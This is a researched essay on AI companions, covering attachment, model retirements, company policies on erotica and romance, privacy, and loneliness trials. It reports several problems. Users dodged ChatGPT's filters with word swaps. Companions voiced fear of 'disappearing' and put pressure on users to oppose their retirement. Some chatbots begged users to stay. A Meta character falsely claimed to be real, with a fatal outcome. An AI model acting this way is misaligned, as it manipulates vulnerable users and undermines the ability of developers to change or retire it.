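In *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) studied what people do when a company changes the software their companion runs on. They analysed 41,867 posts and comments from the same forum, 43 survey responses and 13 interviews, mostly with women. Eight interviewees volunteered that they were autistic or had ADHD, and about half described past trauma, including bereavement. None had set out to find romance. Five had human partners, and only one of those was hiding the AI relationship.

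Keeping a companion took a lot of work. People stored records of the relationship in Google Docs and trimmed them when they got too long for the chatbot's memory. After an update, they repeated familiar phrases to bring back the old personality. One person wrote "glow" instead of "love" to avoid triggering ChatGPT's safety rules. Others copied their records and instructions to Claude, Grok or Gemini and continued the relationship there. One said her companion still said the same things on Grok, "maybe a little less poetic".

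Defenders can point out that these people understood the technology well and were actively shaping their relationships. Critics can reply that someone who can't let go would be expected to make this much effort. They could also point out that some companions expressed panic or a fear of "disappearing" when a move was being considered. Lee and colleagues think this probably motivated their human partners to act. If so, some of the effort was a response to the kind of emotional pressure that critics object to.

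Lee and colleagues doubt that restrictive safety rules work well, because people who want a companion find ways around them. Their evidence is limited, since they recruited mainly in communities of people with AI companions, where people who gave up after a refusal were unlikely to be found. A few participants preferred the newer model, including one who said her companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic".

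### Replika in 2023 and GPT-4o in 2025 and 2026

In late 2020, Luka, the company behind Replika, put some of the app's features behind a paywall, and many users found that their companions would no longer give them virtual hugs. Luka called this an unintended side effect, according to *Corporate responsibility for the termination of digital friends* (Munn and Weijers, 2021).

Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, after Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had acted against it out of concern for children. Adult users then found that companions they had known for months or years had turned cold. Travis Butterworth, who owns a leather shop in Denver, thought of his companion Lily Rose as his wife, and UnHerd quotes him calling her "a shell of her former self". The reaction was so strong that Replika posted information about suicide prevention. It later restored the feature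 for people who had come to rely on it. *Socio Digital Vulnerability* (2023) argues that the authority and the company treated children as the vulnerable group and overlooked the ways anyone can be vulnerable.

GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, was ChatGPT's default for well over a year until OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Wu (2026) notes in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that OpenAI had presented a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" as one of GPT-5's improvements. One student told Altman that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying customers. In late September, the company confirmed that ChatGPT might switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. It retired GPT-4o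 from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

Some protesters objected for reasons other than losing a companion. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes. A person running a creative business called its loss "a huge blow to business". The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they don't show how widespread either attachment or reliance was. Wu collected 61,846 posts over eight months and found that people also disputed whether the replacements were adequate and whether OpenAI's decisions were reasonable.

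Many protesters said that OpenAI had violated their rights. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote. Mill's principle limits what society may forbid adults to do, but it doesn't oblige a company to keep making something they like. OpenAI was equally free to drop its plan for an adult mode, as it did in March 2026. The protesters need a further argument, such as that a company that encourages people to rely on a companion owes them something when it takes the companion away.

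### Grief as evidence for both sides

Munn and Weijers treat the loss of an AI friend as a significant harm. They hold that people grieve because they have lost something valuable, and that governments and companies should therefore protect these friendships.

Critics see the same grief as a warning. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's concern that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which would make their attachment a safety problem. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) includes the risk of discontinuation in its list of potentially harmful traits. Some of the distress begins before any withdrawal. Wang found that people in deeper relationships worried about their AI lover's "death".

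But people grieve after bad marriages as well as good ones, so grief is evidence of a strong attachment but little evidence that the attachment was good for the person. It would be more useful to know how they were living before the loss and how they coped afterwards. The writer with borderline personality disorder said that living without Solin was possible, though life was much better with him. Another person on the forum felt panic "at the mere thought of losing him". Both would probably grieve, but only the second sounds emotionally dependent.

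Treating grief as a reason to leave a product alone is also risky, because the more attached a company made its users, the harder it would be for a regulator to step in. Defenders can avoid this by asking for an orderly ending instead of a guarantee that the product will continue. Munn and Weijers propose clear statements of risk, reasonable warning of major changes, and information about grief support. Critics could accept all of these, because even someone who should give up a companion may be worse off losing it overnight.

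### Whether the choice is free and informed

The liberty argument depends on users' choices being their own. That is doubtful if someone stays in a chat because the companion has begged them not to go. Defenders can reply that lawmakers should ban the begging but still allow companions. This is a good answer, since at least one companion app has shown no sign of such tactics, but defenders who give it accept that the law may regulate what companies offer to consenting adults.

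A relationship with an AI can be a free choice even if it began when somebody wanted help with a job application. People rarely plan to fall in love with each other either. A better test of freedom than whether they planned it is whether they still want the relationship when they think it over, and whether they could leave.

It is harder to argue that users give informed consent. The investor Mark Cuban objected to Altman's plan partly because "We just don't know yet how addictive LLMs can be." Adults may take unknown risks, as the first people to try any new sport do, but the company should at least tell them what it knows, such as how often its customers try to cut down and fail.

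Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, argues that better information wouldn't be enough, because a relationship with an AI companion includes a third party, the company, which can change how the companion behaves at any time. When a friend turns cold, you can ask them why. A Replika user could ask the companion Lily Rose, but the change was made by Luka, the company behind Replika, which wasn't part of the conversation.

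Lange compares this to *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Cyrano supplies the words that Christian uses to woo Roxane. Even if Roxane knew about the arrangement, she couldn't hold Christian responsible for words that weren't his, and talking to Christian wouldn't reach Cyrano. In the same way, Lange thinks that knowing a companion is software doesn't stop users from expecting commitment, because the company designed it to create that expectation. He concludes that there is a strong moral reason not to build such products, though other considerations could outweigh it.

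Defenders can accept most of this, because it places duties on companies and gives no reason to forbid adults from using companions. They might add that some people adjust their expectations better than Lange allows. One woman on the forum regularly talked with her companion, Wren, about how the code worked, and said that this kept her grounded. But many of the people who grieved for GPT-4o also knew that it was software, so knowing this seems to give limited protection.

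Another remedy is to weaken the company's power. Hausfeld's *Rights against erasure* presents Giulia Trojano's proposal for legal rights against the deletion of digital companions. Some people already run a model on their own computer, where no company can update it. This gives the user complete control over the companion, which solves Lange's problem but will trouble anyone who objects to a partner that can't refuse.

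### Privacy

Sotala doesn't think confiding in a companion is fundamentally worse for privacy than using email or social media, and expects that people will be able to run chatbots without sending data to anyone. Altman wants the law to protect conversations with AI as it protects those with doctors and lawyers. He allows exceptions for automated monitoring for serious misuse and possible human review of the worst cases.

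The comparison with email understates the problem, because a companion asks people how they feel and follows up, while an email service stores what they decide to write. Lange reports that Character.AI's terms gave it permanent rights over what users wrote, including intimate disclosures, even after they deleted their accounts. Few people on the Reddit forum seemed worried, as only 0.9% of posts raised privacy. They may have weighed the risk and accepted it, or never have read the terms.

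Defenders can say that adults are entitled to trade their own secrets for companionship, but much of what people confide is about somebody else. A woman who tells her AI companion about her husband's drinking also gives a company information about him that he never agreed to share.

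## How companies decide what people will accept

In most places no law governs whether a chatbot can flirt with an adult, describe sex or appear as a person, so a few companies decide which companions adults can choose from. xAI sells sexualised characters, Microsoft refuses to make them, and OpenAI promised erotica, spent five months preparing it and then stopped.

### OpenAI's adult mode

In early 2025, well before it planned to change ChatGPT, OpenAI relaxed its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Wilkins quotes the new wording in *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut*: "only sexual content involving minors is considered prohibited". ChatGPT continued to refuse most explicit requests.

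In October 2025 Altman announced on X that verified adults would get erotica that December. The post surprised his staff, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. Some were frustrated because OpenAI had introduced a council of outside wellbeing advisers only hours earlier. Altman also suggested erotica would boost growth and revenue. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) adds that his announcement came amid reports that people were spending less time on ChatGPT.

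There was a market for adult AI. Fortune (2025) cites an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that adult AI platforms had taken 14.5% of the market OnlyFans used to dominate, up from 1.5% a year earlier. But people who pay for a specialist erotic site may not want erotica from the chatbot they use at work. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the investor Mark Cuban expected OpenAI to lose business over the plan, because parents would stop their children using ChatGPT.

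OpenAI missed the December date. Fidji Simo, its head of applications, said adult mode would arrive in early 2026, according to Built In's *ChatGPT Is Relaxing Its Rules Around Sexual Content*. At the start of March the company delayed it again to "focus on work that is a higher priority for more users", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. On 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely.

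The version OpenAI had been preparing would have written explicit text but produced no erotic images, voice or video. A spokeswoman called it "smut rather than pornography", and Futurism reports that OpenAI compared it to romance novels and said it would encourage users to seek real-world relationships. Keeping to text avoids most objections to sexualised bodies but does little about emotional attachment, which worried OpenAI's advisers most and can form through text alone.

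The council's eight members heard about the plan in January 2026 and opposed it unanimously, although OpenAI had already told them it would go ahead. They argued that AI erotica could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access it. One member, pointing to people who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, said OpenAI risked building a "sexy suicide coach".

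Some employees had similar concerns, warning of compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme material, and users who would give up real relationships. Others questioned how the plan fit OpenAI's mission of building AI that benefits humanity. Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president in charge of product policy, told colleagues she opposed the plan, and OpenAI later fired her. The company alleges that she discriminated against a male employee and says her departure was unrelated to any issue she raised. She calls the allegation "absolutely false", Futurism reports. No public evidence shows which account is right, so her dismissal is poor evidence about how OpenAI treated dissent.

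OpenAI also ran into technical problems. It had trained its models to avoid sexual content, so engineers had to undo some of that training using data that included it. The retrained models also produced scenes of bestiality and incest, which were hard to filter out, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). OpenAI also struggled to allow erotica while reliably blocking scenes of coercion or child abuse.

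Filtering sexual content is harder than blocking a list of words. The same sentence can be acceptable between two adult characters and criminal in some countries if one of them is 15, and a user may have mentioned that character's age 40 messages earlier. A strict filter would spoil many legal stories, while a loose one would let some illegal ones through. With hundreds of millions of users, even a very low failure rate would produce many failures. OpenAI's age-prediction system also made errors, at one point mistaking about 12% of minors for adults.

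Investors may have had the most influence. Two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that some investors saw a "relatively small upside" and wondered why OpenAI would risk its reputation for it. The company already faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and that same week it listed them among the main risks to its business. TechSpot connects the investors' unease to the scandal over Grok's images of undressed people, which had led some places to ban the chatbot.

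A spokesperson for OpenAI confirmed in March that its erotic model was "on hold", not cancelled (Business Today, 2026). OpenAI promised "long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments" before it decides. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* links the promise to the lack of hard data on those effects. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) found that ChatGPT still refused explicit requests and that the company had set no date. OpenAI has also kept working on criminal content, and in November it released a tool for detecting child sexual abuse material, described in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*.

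The promised research is sensible given how little is known, but it could also let OpenAI postpone a decision for as long as it likes. OpenAI gave no deadline and didn't say what result would lead it to launch or cancel the feature. A useful study would be awkward to run, because the company would have to give explicit chats to some consenting adults, withhold them from others, and compare the two groups over months. Studying people who already use erotic chatbots elsewhere would be easier, but it wouldn't show whether the chatbots had changed them.

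### What xAI sells and Microsoft refuses

xAI made the opposite choice. It launched Ani without a long public debate, wrote jealousy and sexual initiative into the character's instructions, and offered its companions to paying subscribers. It also added a "Spicy" mode for sexually explicit images, Asianet Newsable reports. Musk never published evidence for his predictions about relationships and the birth rate, and neither would explain why Ani needs a points system.

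Microsoft drew the clearest line against sexualised characters. "That's just not a service we're going to provide," Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division, said at a conference in October 2025. "Other companies will build that." Fortune (2025) reports that he called such chatbots' abilities "very dangerous". He also promised that Microsoft would never build a sex robot (Windows Central, *we will never build a sex robot*).

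Suleyman's reasons are mostly about people coming to believe that AI is conscious, rather than about sex. In an essay that August, he argued that developers would soon be able to build what he called seemingly conscious AI, software with all the outward signs of consciousness. He thinks some people would believe it was conscious and campaign for its rights, welfare and even citizenship. The American Bazaar reports his fear that this would create another "axis of division" in society. The harm he predicts could happen even if the software weren't conscious.

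Suleyman proposes a rule for designers: "We must build AI for people; not to be a digital person." Willison (2025) quotes him as saying that AI should present itself only as AI, never claim to feel shame, guilt or jealousy, and not try to win people's empathy by claiming to suffer. Ani breaks this rule whether or not it is clothed, because its instructions call for extreme jealousy. A modestly dressed companion that says it was lonely while the user was at work also breaks it. The rule would not stop a chatbot from writing an explicit story about two invented people.

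Suleyman's argument therefore supports only part of Microsoft's refusal. He said in October that seemingly conscious AI was already appearing, mainly in services built around erotica, which explains why he discusses the two together. But a company could follow his rule fully and still sell erotica. To justify refusing to sell it, Microsoft needs another reason, such as a moral objection to pornography or a wish to protect its brand.

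Others could object that Suleyman's rule takes away something users value. Many people who grieved for GPT-4o or Replika knew they were using software and still wanted it to sound like a person. Francesca Rossi, who works on AI ethics at IBM, sees merit in his proposal but raises a practical difficulty. She tells IBM that developers may add natural language, memory and empathy separately because each is useful, and that together these features make software seem conscious, even if nobody intended it.

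Microsoft's own record is mixed. The company created XiaoIce, and its engineers were proud of how long people talked to it. Suleyman has looked forward to AI companions that have a permanent identity and become real friends. This isn't strictly inconsistent, because an AI can have a permanent identity without claiming to suffer or feel jealous, but users may find it hard to treat a lasting friend as a mere tool.

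### Rules on romance

Companies find it much easier to write rules about sex than about romance. Anthropic's usage policy bans erotic chats with its chatbot, Claude. The December 2024 version of Google's generative AI policy bans sexually explicit content made for gratification, with exceptions for purposes such as education and art, but has no separate rule on romance.

After Altman's announcement, Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic who works on Claude's character, wrote that people wrongly conflate AI erotica with AI romantic relationships. In the post, which 404 Media quotes, she said the relationships worried her more because they would make users "pretty vulnerable to the AI company in many ways". Lange's argument about a company's power over a companion gives one reason to agree with her. Someone with an AI husband may lose him when the company updates the model, while someone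 who reads an erotic story loses little.

Her post was a personal view, not company policy. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, takes a looser approach to emotional reliance. Claude may give emotional support but should show that it cares about the user having other sources of support. It should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend who cares about someone's wellbeing is.

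Oddly, Anthropic flatly bans explicit sex, although Askell worries more about romance. This is probably because explicit sex is easier to recognise. Anthropic would have to decide whether a rule against romance covered a widow who calls Claude "dear", a novelist rehearsing a love scene, or a lonely man who says goodnight to it every evening. Campaigners against pornography would draw the line elsewhere. NCOSE responded to Altman by saying that nobody, including adults, should have erotic role-play with a chatbot.

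OpenAI decides what to allow mainly by the user's age. Altman wanted ChatGPT to flirt with adults who asked it to, while OpenAI tells its models to take extra care over romantic or sexualised role-play with teenagers.

Meta had the most permissive chatbot rules known at a large company. In August 2025 the news agency Reuters obtained its internal standards, which allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and deleted that passage after Reuters asked about it. The rules still allowed romantic role-play with adults.

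Reuters also reported on a 76-year-old man from New Jersey whose mind had been failing since a stroke. A flirtatious Meta character called Big sis Billie assured him she was real and gave him an address in New York. He fell on his way to meet her and died of his injuries. In Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta’s AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), Robert Mahari of Stanford's CodeX centre says the case shows that adults can be vulnerable too. He worries that policymakers will concentrate on age checks and leave adults with few safeguards. A rule against characters claiming to be real people would have addressed this danger directly without stopping any adult from enjoying a romance.

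### Designing a face people will accept

A company that gives its chatbot an animated avatar has to guess what people will like, because pollsters have hardly asked about avatars. Designers who want broad acceptance have mostly chosen cartoon faces, characters that users can hide, and non-human forms.

Microsoft combined all of them in Mico, which it launched in October 2025 on the day Suleyman ruled out erotica. Mico is a rounded, glowing blob with a simple face. It appears when people talk aloud to Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, and changes colour and expression as they speak. Users can turn it off. Tapping it repeatedly can turn it into Clippy, the animated paperclip that interrupted Microsoft Office users in the late 1990s and became widely known as an example of irritating software.

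Each choice in Mico's design removes a likely complaint. A cartoon face doesn't invite comparison with a real one, so it avoids the discomfort that nearly human figures can cause. A blob can't be accused of demeaning women, and it has no race or age to argue about. An off switch satisfies users who want no face at all, and Office users would have welcomed one for Clippy. But Mico appeared by default in voice conversations, and many people never change default settings.

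A companion that looks harmless can still be harmful. Ani is a cartoon too, and testers got Grok's red panda to talk about sex. What a character says depends on its instructions and model, and a company can combine either with any appearance.

Mico also fits poorly with Suleyman's rule. If a user describes a bad day, Mico's face changes to look sorry. It doesn't say that it has feelings, and few adults would conclude that a blob does from one sad look. Still, Rossi lists an animated avatar among the things that can make software seem like a person. Microsoft could test whether Mico has this effect by showing it to a random selection of new users, hiding it from the rest, and asking both groups what they think Copilot feels.

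Microsoft was more cautious with human faces. In an experiment called Portraits, also in autumn 2025, it let users choose an animated person to go with Copilot's voice. The company made the portraits look stylised instead of photographic, kept the trial to adults and limited how long anyone could use them each day. Microsoft presumably set the daily limit because it thought people might talk to a face for too long.

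Razer, which makes gaming equipment, left more of the decision to its customers. In January 2026 it showed Project AVA, a glass cylinder for the desk containing an animated figure about 14 centimetres tall. Buyers could choose from characters including an anime-style young woman called Kira, a muscular tattooed man called Zane, a likeness of the e-sports champion Faker, and an abstract non-human shape. The version on show ran on xAI's Grok.

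Razer can use a range of characters to sell both to people who want an anime girl and to people who would be embarrassed to have one on their desk. The company can also learn which characters buyers prefer. But those preferences would only reflect the views of people willing to buy a talking desktop figure, and the colleagues and relatives who have to look at it might feel differently.

### The Friend pendant

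The start-up Friend found that some people object strongly to the very idea of an AI companion. It sells a $129 plastic pendant that listens to its wearer's surroundings through a microphone and comments by text message. The device has no face and no sexual script. In September 2025 the company spent more than $1 million on advertisements throughout the New York subway, many of them mostly white space with a short slogan. One read, "I'll never bail on our dinner plans."

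People soon covered many of the posters in graffiti, urging readers to make real friends, accusing the company of profiting from loneliness and calling the pendant a surveillance device. Avi Schiffmann, Friend's founder, told the trade magazine Adweek that he had expected this. He said he knew New Yorkers disliked AI and had left white space on the posters so that they could write on it.

The graffiti shows that some people were hostile, but it is a poor measure of how common that hostility was. A few dozen determined people could deface a great many posters, and passengers who liked the idea had no reason to write anything. People also objected to different things. Someone who dislikes a microphone that records bystanders might not mind a companion that only reads what its user types.

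Schiffmann's explanation may be true, or he may have been making the best of an embarrassment. The campaign made a small company famous, which doesn't mean that the public accepted its product. But a company can profit without wide acceptance, because it needs only a few buyers among the millions who see its posters. This is one way companies and pollsters differ on what counts as acceptance. Verasight found that 8% of Americans were likely to consider an AI romance, and a business could do very well by selling to a fraction of them, even if the other 92% disapproved.

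### What the Stanford workshop proposed

Some of the companies discussed their choices with their critics at a workshop at Stanford University on 17 November 2025. The participants included academics and people from OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, Character.AI, the campaign group Common Sense Media, and the research organisations RAND and Data & Society. Anthropic helped organise the workshop, and two of the seven people who wrote the resulting report were Anthropic members of the organising team. Linthicum does not list xAI among the participants.

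In the report, published in September 2026, Linthicum and the other authors propose that companions should help people practise human relationships, not replace them. For example, a shy user might rehearse asking a colleague to lunch, and the companion would then encourage them to do it. The authors want companies to build safeguards and resist the incentive to maximise engagement. They ask academics for long-term studies and shared tests, and policymakers for standards on age assurance and legal liability. They also want companies to share more data with independent researchers, who can't otherwise see how people use these products. Sharing data would help with the research OpenAI has promised.

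The report favours having a phone or computer verify its owner's age once, instead of having every app do so separately. It acknowledges that no trusted third party can yet do this on a large scale. Participants disagreed about how much emotional intimacy an AI companion should foster.

The idea of a practice ground suits someone who is lonely because they are nervous. It suits Vera much less well, because her family and friends live abroad and she lacks people to practise on. It also conflicts with many companies' business models, since a user who makes human friends may cancel their subscription. Companies that endorse the idea could show they mean it by publishing how many users cut down after making friends, and by rewarding their product teams when this happens.

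The proposals carry some weight because the companies took part and had a chance to say what was impractical. Their participation may also have softened the proposals, since a group that includes OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI is unlikely to conclude that nobody should sell companions.

### Moral limit, business risk or marketing problem

Companies usually describe their limits in moral terms. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published the day the shelving of adult mode became public, presents its models' purpose as benefiting users, not raising revenue or time on the site. The best evidence of a moral limit would be a company keeping to it despite losing significant revenue. Microsoft's refusal is sincere as far as anyone can tell, but the company gave up little revenue because most of Copilot's users are at work. Anthropic also sells mainly to businesses. Neither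 has had to give up a large, profitable market it was already serving.

In August 2026, OpenAI launched a teen version of ChatGPT that is not allowed to suggest it has feelings for the user. In *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, the technology writer Mike Elgan (2026) argues that the company therefore knows how to remove harmful features and keeps them for adults because they are profitable. But we would also expect someone who sincerely believes in adult choice to set different rules for adults.

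Business risk is the explanation that best fits the history of adult mode. OpenAI went ahead after its own advisers objected unanimously and stopped only after investors objected too. It closed its video app, Sora, the same week, and Axios thinks it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Gus Hurwitz, a law scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, told Axios he would see the retreat first as "simply a pure business decision". The order of events doesn't prove that business risk was the reason, because the filtering problems alone might have stopped the launch, and most of what is known about the investors comes from unnamed sources.

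Business risk and morality are also hard to separate. Investors feared lawsuits and scandal, which arise because other people think erotic chatbots hurt children or encourage dependence. Jessica Ji of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Axios that public pressure over child safety and mental health had grown steadily since Altman's announcement. OpenAI may have been responding to other people's moral objections even if it had none of its own.

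Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has come closest to treating disapproval as temporary. In a podcast interview in spring 2025, he said the average American has fewer than three friends and wants far more. He acknowledged a stigma around AI companions, but expected society to find the words to explain why they are valuable. Friend and OpenAI have tried to speed up that sort of change, Friend with posters meant to start an argument and OpenAI with a more respectable comparison, "smut rather than pornography".

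So far there is little sign that familiarity or advertising softens opinion. Many Americans are still undecided, but young adults, who know these products best, are no more favourable than older adults. Pollsters could repeat Pew's June 2026 question every year to see whether opinion softens as people become more familiar with the products or see more advertising.

If business risk sets most of the limits, companies with little to lose will have the weakest ones. The Next Web points out that smaller firms, which attract less scrutiny, already supply AI erotica, so OpenAI's retreat may simply have left adults with less careful suppliers. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) concludes that companies' voluntary commitment to safety is not enough, although it finds little evidence so far that particular design features cause harm across the population.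 Mahari wants regulators to change companies' financial incentives so that they earn no more when lonely customers talk for longer.

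## Whether companion use causes loneliness and dependence

Gallup found that young people who use AI for companionship report more loneliness than those who don't. Critics treat results like this as evidence of harm, and defenders reply that lonely people have the most reason to want a companion. The correlation can't settle the argument, because either explanation could produce it, as could a separate factor that leads to both loneliness and companion use.

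### Three explanations for one correlation

Loneliness may lead people to use AI companions. Using them may also make people lonelier, for example if someone spends the evening on Replika instead of going out. Something else may also cause both loneliness and companion use. For example, a man who loses his job also loses his colleagues' company and has more hours to fill, so he might become lonelier and chat more without either causing the other. All three explanations can be true at once.

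The first of these effects could hide a real benefit. If 200 of 1,000 adults are lonely, and 20% of the lonely adults and 5% of the rest use a companion, there will be 80 users. Half of them will be lonely, compared with 17% of non-users. If the companion then ends loneliness for a quarter of its lonely users, 37.5% of users will still be lonely, more than twice the rate among non-users, even though the companion reduced loneliness and harmed no one.

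Headlines often leave out uncertainty about cause and effect. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes lower wellbeing among people with limited social networks who turned to companions for emotional support. The research behind it, *The Rise of AI Companions*, surveyed Character.AI users only once, so some of them may have confided in a chatbot because they already felt bad.

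In a randomised trial, researchers decide by chance who gets the chatbot. Lonely people and people who have just lost their jobs then end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers, so any difference at the end comes from the chatbot or from luck. But the result depends on what the other group did instead. A chatbot might help more than sitting alone but less than phoning a friend. And if researchers assign the chatbot but let participants choose how long to chat, differences between heavy and light users may arise because lonelier people chat more.

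### Relief after a conversation

There is fairly good evidence that AI companions relieve loneliness for a short time. In one of several studies in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2026), an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as interacting with another person did, and more than watching YouTube videos. In another, it reduced loneliness consistently over a week. Feeling heard explained much of the relief. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites research in which chatbots reduced anxiety as part of structured mental health programmes, but ordinary companion apps lack that structure.

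The psychologist Nicholas Epley doubts that such conversations create a connection. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that talking to a chatbot "doesn't get that sense of being known by another person". He and De Freitas could both be right, because a user may feel heard during a chat and still be aware later that no other person knows about her day.

How much people get from talking to an AI also depends on whether they wanted to. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. Participants then had a five-minute text chat with one or the other, assigned at random regardless of preference. Among the 944 people in the final analysis, those who had wanted an AI and got one rated the chat higher than people who talked to a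 human. Those who had wanted a human and got an AI found it about as empathic and enjoyable as a human partner. The AI's replies scored as equally empathic in both groups on an automated rating, so the difference seems to have come from the participants.

The longer trials mostly gave people a chatbot they hadn't asked for, so the trials may understate the relief that willing users get.

### Trials lasting two to four weeks

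Four trials followed people for longer. *Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) studied new university students in Canada, and *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared a companion with word games. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute.

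| Trial | People | Length | What the researchers varied at random | Result for loneliness or social health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 296 students | 2 weeks | Supportive chatbot, fellow student or one-sentence diary | Only texting a student reduced loneliness |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 3 weeks | Companion chatbot or word games | No overall difference |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults | 4 weeks | Text or voice, and the topic | No significant difference between versions |
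| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 UK adults | 4 weeks | How far the AI sought a relationship, the topic, and memory | No significant difference between versions |

The two larger trials can't show whether using a chatbot at all makes people lonelier, because they compared versions of a chatbot with each other. Only the two smaller trials compared a chatbot with something else.

Texting a fellow student reduced loneliness by around nine per cent, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot did no better than writing one sentence a day in a diary. Li, quoted in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), said this surprised the researchers, who had designed the chatbot to be an ideal supportive friend. A fellow student is a demanding comparison, because the student might become a real friend and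 first-semester students are unusually keen to make friends. But housebound people can text strangers too, and the result suggests that a scheme to pair them with someone to text would be worth trying before concluding that a chatbot is the best they can hope for.

Guingrich and Graziano found no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships, but with only about 90 people in each group, the trial could have missed a modest harm or benefit. A trial of that size can reliably detect only fairly large effects, of about 0.4 standard deviations (a measure of how spread out people's scores are) or more, or somewhat smaller ones if the analysis adjusts for earlier scores. Their follow-up is stronger evidence against critics' concerns. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving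 Targets* (2026). This suggests that not everyone who tries a companion forms a habit of using it, though people who seek one out may respond differently from those asked to use one for a study.

In the OpenAI and MIT trial, participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or subjects of their own choice. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. In the revised paper, none of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on any of these four outcomes. The version that Fang and colleagues released in March 2025 had reported some effects of voice and topic, so older accounts of the trial can be misleading.

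Four of the paper's 11 authors worked at OpenAI, which has a stake in the answer. A bigger worry is that the results would leave out anyone who found the conversations upsetting and stopped. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 remained in the final analysis, and the researchers excluded many of the others for missing tasks or using the chatbot too little.

### Adjusting how far an AI seeks a relationship

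Kirk and colleagues altered a chatbot model's internal calculations to vary how strongly it seeks a relationship while changing as little else as possible. A developer would normally do this with written instructions, but users can partly undo those by telling the chatbot to act more like a tool.

As a language model processes text, it represents each fragment as a long list of numbers and updates that list layer by layer. The researchers found another list, called a steering vector, that corresponds to relationship-seeking, and added a multiple of it at one layer:

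h′ = h + λv

Here h is the model's usual list of numbers, v is the steering vector, h′ is the result and λ (lambda) is the dose. At λ = 0 the model, Meta's Llama 3.1, behaves normally. At λ = 1 it jokes, expresses emotion, claims experiences it never had and shows interest in a bond with the user. At λ = −1 it is cold and formal.

To find v, the researchers collected about 16,000 pairs of replies, each with one relationship-seeking reply and one relationship-avoiding reply. They adjusted v until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely. In a test with 297 people, the AI seemed steadily more sociable as more of v was added, with little loss of coherence. When simulated users demanded a change of style, the steered model's score moved by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, while the scores of models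 that relied on written instructions moved by about four points.

The method didn't completely separate relationship-seeking from sycophancy. In the team's tests, sycophancy rose from 37% to 89% as λ increased from −1.5 to 1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used. Some of the apparent response to friendliness may therefore be a response to flattery.

In the main trial, each participant talked to one of five versions of the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers also decided at random whether people discussed emotional topics or UK politics with the AI, and whether it remembered earlier conversations.

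Making the AI more relationship-seeking (raising λ) didn't always increase its effects. Its appeal, users' attachment and their interest in future AI companionship all peaked at around λ = 0.5. All three were lower at λ = 1, perhaps because people dislike an AI that seems to try too hard. The researchers then scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that the typical 2025 model was about as relationship-seeking as their own model at λ = 0.28. A company that gave users what they liked would probably move closer to the level that produces the most attachment, and users' dislike of pushy companions would stop it only after it had passed that level.

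### Liking it less and wanting it more

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the urge to repeat it. They usually go together, but a gambler may feel driven to play long after it stops being fun. Kirk and colleagues looked for early signs that liking and wanting were diverging.

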